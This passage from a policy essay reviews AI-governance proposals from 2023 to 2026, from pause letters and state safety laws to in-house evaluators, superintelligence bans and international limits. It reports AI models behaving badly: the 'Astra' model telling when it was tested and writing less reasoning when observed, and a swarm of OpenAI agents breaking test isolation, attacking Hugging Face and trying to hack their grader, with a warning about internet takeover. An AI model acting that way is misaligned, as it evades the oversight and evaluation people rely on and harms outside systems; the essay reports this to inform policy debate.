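Part of the disagreement concerns a 2023 magazine article in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. Levin regularly hears people cite the idea, sometimes in ways that seem to make milder proposals look reasonable, but often as evidence that those who worry about AI want to do crazy things. One critic thought the article had helped overall. Levin and the critic agreed that public warnings from well-known scientists had done good, so they differ mainly over demands for drastic action.

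### Radical tactics and radical demands

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the effect of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants first read about an activist group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately, then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same.

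In some versions of the climate experiment, the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years. In others, it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its tactics also varied: it either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at company employees' cars. When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 points, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Support rose by about the same relative amount in the animal rights experiment. Participants seem to have judged the moderates less radical by comparison.

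Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the climate experiment, the published averages imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of roughly 2 points to a gain of 3. This is evidence against both a large gain from demanding more and the large loss that Levin fears, at least among the public. The demands did reduce support for the group making them. In the animal rights experiment, calling for an end to all use of animals cut the group's average support from 4.5 to 2.5, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused.

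Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have favoured the moderates. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easy to notice. In politics, opponents can also tell the public that the two groups are really one group. Leicht has a similar worry about AI safety organisations that share funders.

Later work also concerns tactics more than demands. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran one experiment with 485 people about a British campus food protest and another with 455 people about an American anti-fracking movement. A radical wing raised support for moderates in the first experiment and lowered support for the radicals themselves in the second. In another study, researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022. Greater awareness of the group was associated with greater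 support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth, though a survey of this kind cannot rule out other causes.

Extreme protest can still damage the movement behind it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which such protest made people identify less with the movement. A separate moderate group may gain from the contrast even while the radicals lose support.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing a demand for an AI ban changes support for milder AI rules. Researchers could test this by showing the demand to a random half of participants before asking everyone whether they support audits. The participants would need to include legislative staff, because Levin's argument is about busy policymakers rather than the public.

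Existing studies of AI messages were designed to answer other questions. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message raised concern about AI the most, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation the most. The research firm Engagious (2026) ran focus groups in August 2026 and found that warnings of catastrophe sounded speculative to participants until it told them about the attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform. Most had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. This is weak evidence because focus groups are small and the firm changed its script between rounds, but it suggests that a warning event may change few minds unless someone explains it.

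### Public support and government consent

Majority support in a poll is not enough to get a rule adopted. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but he continued to oppose a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his Treasury secretary: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

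Governments can ignore such majorities partly because voters choose between candidates on many issues at once. The Los Angeles Times also reports that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so neither could count on winning votes by acting. Chinese leaders face no competitive national elections, so public support there is an even poorer guide to what the government would sign.

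Polls are most useful for checking the reasons behind rejecting a rule. If legislators reject mandatory testing because they think voters would punish them for it, the polls are good evidence that they are wrong. But American polls can't show whether China would keep training, so legislators who reject the strict rule for that reason would need evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

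## What happened to AI rules once called unrealistic, 2023 to 2026

Polls can correct a mistaken belief about voters, but many predictions about AI rules concern what companies and governments will do, and those have to be checked against events. Between 2023 and 2026, people called five kinds of proposal unrealistic: slowing development, binding safety laws, outside evaluators inside companies, a ban on superintelligence, and international limits. By December 2026, companies had voluntarily accepted evaluators and a little slowing, and three American states had passed binding laws, but no government had limited the training of frontier systems.

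### Slowing development

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree, and wrote that society had paused dangerous technologies before and could do so again. The next month, Bill Gates told Reuters that he didn't understand who could stop, and questioned whether every country would agree to. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July.

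Amodei objects to the letter for a different reason, writing in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have made good use of the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he thinks studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is about usefulness, not feasibility, and it covers only technical research. In the same essay he says slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate, which would have been an advantage in 2023 too.

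Dario Amodei also doubted that a pause was feasible. In an early 2025 interview described in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he said the arguments about AI's dangers were strong enough to worry him but not to make two rival superpowers stop. In January 2026, he wrote that AI was such a prize that it was "very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it at all", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026).

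His company's position then changed in stages. In June 2026, Anthropic discussed a pause that would take effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the reasoning was that a laboratory stopping alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. In July, the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the American government to support developing tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask it to slow anything yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi credits this distinction with attracting people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary.

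Amodei's September essay went further and asked for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

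The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company expressed support within days, but President Trump refused. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. According to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, he said the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

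On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He will extend the delay if safety work is not far enough along by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable ones.

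The delay was a real but small concession to safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if the company made no progress for six weeks and then continued at that speed, it would make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did at the old speed. In fact, smaller experiments are continuing. In an article for the AI Futures Project, Lifland gives a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

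Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when it is ready to resume. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, before the essay presented the delay as a safety measure. The blog also says the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

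OpenAI has slowed down at times too. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that the company paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. In late September the company held back a later version, Astra 6.1, because it failed to meet internal safety standards. Competition therefore does not make unilateral restraint impossible, though the companies have so far managed it only for weeks at a time.

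A longer slowdown would probably need government action, and people disagree about whether governments could act now. The July letter says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could make its own companies slow down today with almost no preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving their most capable models. Both could be right, since the letter covers companies and countries worldwide and the proposal covers only American companies. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier. A temporary pause is the crudest version of the rule, but it may be the easiest to administer because it would need less measurement than a limit on the rate of progress. Trump and Amodei reject such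 a pause.

Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable on the day he announced the delay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Evidence that China was willing to join could change Amodei's mind only if he answered yes, because his objection would then be about feasibility.

### Binding safety laws

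In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost, and so could have missed smaller ones that were just as dangerous. OpenAI had also opposed the bill, arguing that states should leave the regulation of frontier AI to Congress, which still has not regulated it more than two years later.

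Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he feared that a law written before the risks were clear would require the wrong precautions. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the effort while major risks are left out. A legislature usually can't revise a law as quickly as a company can revise its own rules.

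Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Like SB 1047, it covers safety plans and incident reports, but it leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law will require independent audits, one of the main provisions California dropped, from 2028, so California's milder law evidently did not prevent a stricter one elsewhere. California has gone only as far as regulating auditors, and it is too early to tell whether SB 53 has weakened the pressure there to require audits.

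The effect of disclosure laws also depends on how companies comply. thezvi notes that Anthropic already had a safety policy and wrote a separate document to satisfy SB 53. He expects that a company could meet a legal duty to publish risk reports without revealing much, unless an independent reviewer judged the reports' quality.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for stronger rules. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.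 Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that the proposal went beyond Trump's executive order that month, which relied on voluntary testing.

The June proposal was weaker than the strict rule because it did not cover training, but Amodei added training in November. His outline for federal legislation would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from building its successor without human involvement. In June, Amodei had written that policymakers shouldn't get ahead of present dangers, and limits on training had seemed to be the part of the strict rule that leading companies like his were least likely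 to accept.

His request shows how quickly a company's refusal can become outdated, though it does not show that other companies would agree or that Congress would pass such a law. A researcher who in June dropped the idea of a power to stop training, because Anthropic had not asked for it, would have had little to offer in November, when the details of such a power became a practical question.

Federal law remains the largest gap. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing any national safety rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against this. The dispute will return with any federal bill. Amodei wants national rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want complying with them to protect companies from lawsuits. thezvi agrees on both points, but thinks states could accept national rules on issues such as deepfakes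 and the labelling of AI content.

### Evaluators inside companies

It is hard to find anyone who said that companies would never let outside evaluators work in their offices, perhaps because few people proposed it. The 2023 writers on AI governance described the closest objection, a general reaction that companies would never agree to ambitious safety standards. In 2025, Narayanan and colleagues raised a more specific doubt, that too few auditors had the skill and access to do the job.

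In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give an outside team ongoing access like that of employees, including desks, badges and company laptops. The team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. By the end of November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic reported that evaluators had begun work.

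thezvi says that the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is common with voluntary commitments, so counting the companies that have agreed would overstate how much has changed.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator working beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay would eventually apply for a job there, while one who earned a similar salary would probably depend on the company's own backers for it. He thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed.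 The New Indian Express adds that Anthropic invites the evaluators and can remove some material from their reports.

These are good reasons to doubt that an evaluator would stop a company determined to go ahead, but an evaluator without that power can still tell people things they would not otherwise know. METR's estimate that Anthropic was working about twice as fast as a year earlier came from internal data and staff interviews. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in described behaviour that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet. The best example of what evaluators lack is the Astra case, in which the testers reported their doubts but had no authority to delay the release.

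Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says that regulation will be weaker until researchers develop scientifically valid ways to test models. A law would not solve this problem, because if a model can recognise a test, an inspector with legal powers will be nearly as uncertain as a volunteer. The inspector could at least refuse permission, which would be the correct response under a rule requiring strong evidence of safety.

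As of December 2026, evaluators work inside at least one leading company, but no American law requires companies to host them. Amodei wants Congress to require it. The proposal therefore became feasible as a voluntary practice within a few months, but it has not yet been seriously tested as a binding rule.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed such a ban in bills, but neither country has enacted one.

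Winter and Bullock wrote in 2026 that a treaty against frontier development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and a reply to Miotti in *Persuasion* also called his proposed ban unrealistic. Both forecasts have held so far, though both are recent. The statement's two conditions also make it unclear what a government would be accepting. The ban might be short if it ended once most scientists were satisfied, but it could be permanent if lifting it required near-unanimity.

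Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. Someone who hears about a proposal to ban superintelligence could now reasonably think it would ban the chatbots people already use. Campaigners will have to define the systems they want to ban by what they can do, which a workable law would have required anyway.

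Part of the ban's aim has gained more acceptance than the ban itself. Many people expect superintelligence, if it arrives soon, to come from AI systems that design better AI systems without much human help. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent that, and Anthropic's 14-day rule is a much shorter voluntary version. But a waiting period only slows the process. A company that waited 90 days between generations could still build four in a year if each took almost no time to train.

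### International limits

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on clear international prohibitions by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not done so, and nothing suggests they will. On November 23, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, which in effect moves the deadline to late 2027.

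Amodei ranked four possible agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments by how hard they would be to reach:

- The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
- A harder one would require governments to have models tested before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
- A still harder one would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
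- The hardest would substantially slow all frontier development, or pause it.

Governments have not yet agreed on even the easiest rules. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, Amodei said he hoped they would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to *Silly* (2026), from A Plebe's Site, a blog hostile to the idea. Afterwards the White House announced a hotline for AI incidents and further cooperation, but no ban. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

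The military point resembles an earlier agreement. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Extending that principle to other military decisions would be progress, but it would not affect how companies train models. The 2024 agreement also required neither government to give up anything it was known to want.

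A different group of countries has backed testing before release. On November 9, six governments, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised in Washington.

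Amodei's order reflects how much each measure would require a government to give up, but ranking the measures by how easily inspectors could check them would give a different order. A Plebe's Site considers all such agreements foolish, but it raises a fair question about how anyone would detect a secret weapons project that used AI. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, while nobody can see from outside how fast a model is improving. It recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because, unlike atmospheric tests, they could not be detected from a distance. A limit on very large training runs would be harder to negotiate than a speed limit, but it might be easier to verify.

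China's government has rejected Amodei's plan, though not necessarily every slowdown. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and ruthless competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. The plan made this reaction likely, because China would have to cooperate while the United States tightened chip controls to preserve its lead. The Indian Express reports that Amodei thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that China will not accept any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

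A model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, helps explain the difficulty. Two countries race, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The country behind stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips does not stop it. If the model is right, giving Beijing evidence about incidents would do more for an agreement than export controls would.

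In the model, agreement also becomes less likely as the winner's expected advantage grows. Trump justified his refusal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei repeated the phrase approvingly after a White House meeting in September, although he added that the technology has very real risks. If leaders in both countries believe it, they have a strong reason to refuse the third and fourth measures on his list. But Chinese leaders also worry about AI. Xi said in July that it should always remain under human control, and his minister of state security has described American models, including Anthropic's Claude, as new threats to China's cybersecurity.

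### The White House accord

About two weeks after dismissing fears about AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies and called it "morally binding". The one-page accord creates no penalties, so a company that broke it would face only political pressure and damage to its reputation, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. But the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

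The accord is therefore a useful test of whether weak agreements lead to binding ones or replace them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Musk said the companies would be "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each grading only its own. Before the accord, The Korea Times recommended starting with voluntary pledges and independent evaluation, then moving to binding rules and an international body to enforce them.

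Others read the commitments as a substitute for law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Trump said the companies were "going to police themselves". Tabassi had already warned that companies control the audits under voluntary commitments until they make the details public.

The accord may also be weaker than an alternative the companies could have had. According to an opinion column in The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI each telephoned Trump in August to oppose a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. The proposal failed, and a month later the same three companies signed the accord, which has no common body. This does not show that the accord crowded out the stronger proposal,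 which failed before the accord existed. It does suggest that the accord passed partly because it left out what those companies disliked.

Earlier pledges set a mixed precedent. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Within months, Biden's executive order on AI added a binding reporting requirement, but Trump rescinded the order. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. California's SB 53 made a similar commitment binding the next year. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading companies have now set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, though they have no common benchmark.

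Voluntary promises to publish plans became law, and companies probably accepted the law more easily because they already had plans. Outside testing has taken longer. Companies promised a version of it in 2023 and promised audits in 2026, but federal law still doesn't require them to arrange either. No voluntary pledge has yet led to a legal power to stop training.

Two months is too short to judge whether the new accord makes binding rules more or less likely. Amodei cited it in November when he proposed binding rules, but he had already asked for mandatory testing in June, so the accord did not cause his request. Congress has not passed a frontier safety law since September, but it had not passed one before then either. Better evidence will come in 2027 if legislators copy the accord's audits into a bill or cite the accord as a reason not to pass one.

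### Why positions changed

The July break-in is the most obvious explanation for the change of mood in 2026. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated on a message board during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Amodei was struck that agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He warned that a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

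But the break-in cannot explain the whole change, because Anthropic had already called for mandatory testing and discussed a conditional pause in June. Amodei's reason then was that Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, was good enough at finding security flaws to threaten banks and infrastructure. Growing capabilities therefore explain the June proposals better than any accident does. By September he gave the faster pace of development and the break-in as separate reasons, and nobody can tell whether either would have been enough alone.

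The break-in also took time to have an effect. The writer Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk that in mid-August people were aware of it but it was not yet a major issue, which fits that month's focus groups, where most participants had never heard of it. Attention grew after METR published its findings on August 26, and again when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the industry of disregarding the risk that AI could annihilate humanity. Leicht had warned that near misses rarely make headlines, and this one apparently did so only after investigators and an insider had explained why it mattered.

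Advocates did some of that explaining. Senator Bernie Sanders and the broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan brought the subject to audiences that safety researchers had rarely reached. Sun had doubted that this alliance would form, because many people on the left distrusted safety researchers as part of Silicon Valley. She thinks anger about data centres brought the two groups together. Advocates had been asking for a pause since 2023 with little success, so their work was not enough by itself. But the break-in would probably have been easier to dismiss as one company's mistake if they had not spent three years describing that kind of failure.

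The effect of the July letter is especially hard to isolate because it appeared at about the time the break-in became public, and because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, who later counted more than 1,300 signatures, treat the letter as evidence of what people close to the technology expect. They recommend preparing now in ways that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Because staff are hard to replace, a letter with that many signatures also puts pressure on an employer, even if no legislator reads it.

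Companies' interests probably shaped the form of the proposals more than their timing. Karpf argues that Amodei asks for rules that suit Anthropic, such as requiring every company to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a plan that would exempt a few powerful laboratories in one country from competition law so that they could agree on standards and a speed limit. Such an agreement could protect the leaders from newer rivals. These conflicts of interest are a good reason for governments to write the rules themselves, but they are not evidence that the danger is invented.

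Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. It listed on November 19 after raising $81 billion, and its price rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed a slowdown, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Other evidence counts against self-interest as a motive. The New Indian Express notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which makes the company unlikely to control its own regulator. TVN24 reports that shares in AI companies fell after the September warnings. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that safety work could slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

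Elections affected governments more than companies. Data centres became an issue in the midterm campaigns. The accord, which came five weeks before the vote, gave Trump a way to respond to concern about AI without supporting a binding law, though nobody has shown that this was his reason for signing. Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. According to an analysis in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, AI decided few races, but strong legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The result came too late to explain the September essay, but it may have affected the timing of Amodei's legislative outline, which he published four weeks after the vote.

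### How the forecasts did

The table lists the clearest predictions about acceptance. Some were demands or hopes that implied a rule could pass.

| Date | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Companies will never agree to ambitious standards | Partly wrong: six promised outside audits |
| 2023 | A pause is nearly impossible (experts in Berkeley) | Right so far |
| Early 2025 | The evidence will not make two superpowers stop (Amodei) | Right so far |
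| January 2026 | Any restraint on AI will be very difficult (Amodei) | Mixed: state laws, but no federal one |
| September 2026 | The slowdown will not happen (Alberto) | Mostly right: Anthropic delayed one training run |
| September 2026 | Coordination on a slowdown is highly unrealistic (Wachter) | Right so far |
| March 2023 | Society can pause AI (open letter) | Wrong so far |
| September 2025 | Governments can agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
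| September 2026 | Trump and Xi might ban AI-made biological weapons (Amodei) | They did not |
| September 2026 | Evaluators will get employee-like access (Anthropic) | Partly right |

Four of the six forecasts of refusal have held up fairly well, and none of the four forecasts of acceptance has fully come true, so always predicting refusal would have worked better than always predicting acceptance. But the four successful forecasts all make nearly the same claim, that governments or rivals will not stop together, so they are closer to one correct prediction than to four. A forecast that something won't happen also counts as correct until it happens, and four of the ten forecasts were less than three months old by early December.

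The forecasts were least accurate when they treated companies as a single group with fixed views. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access within weeks of the idea becoming prominent, while the heads of three other companies were reportedly opposing a common regulator. Forecasts about governments were more accurate at the national and international levels than at the state level. Amodei recalls that until 2026, transparency laws and similar measures felt like the most that was possible, but Illinois passed a law requiring audits that year.

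None of these people gave a probability, so their records are hard to compare. "Highly unrealistic" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 15 per cent chance, and in the earlier calculation that difference would decide whether the strict rule was worth preparing. Organisations that drop proposals because they seem infeasible could write down the probability they assign to each one and the date by which they expect to know the outcome. Without such records, people tend to remember the forecasts that came true.
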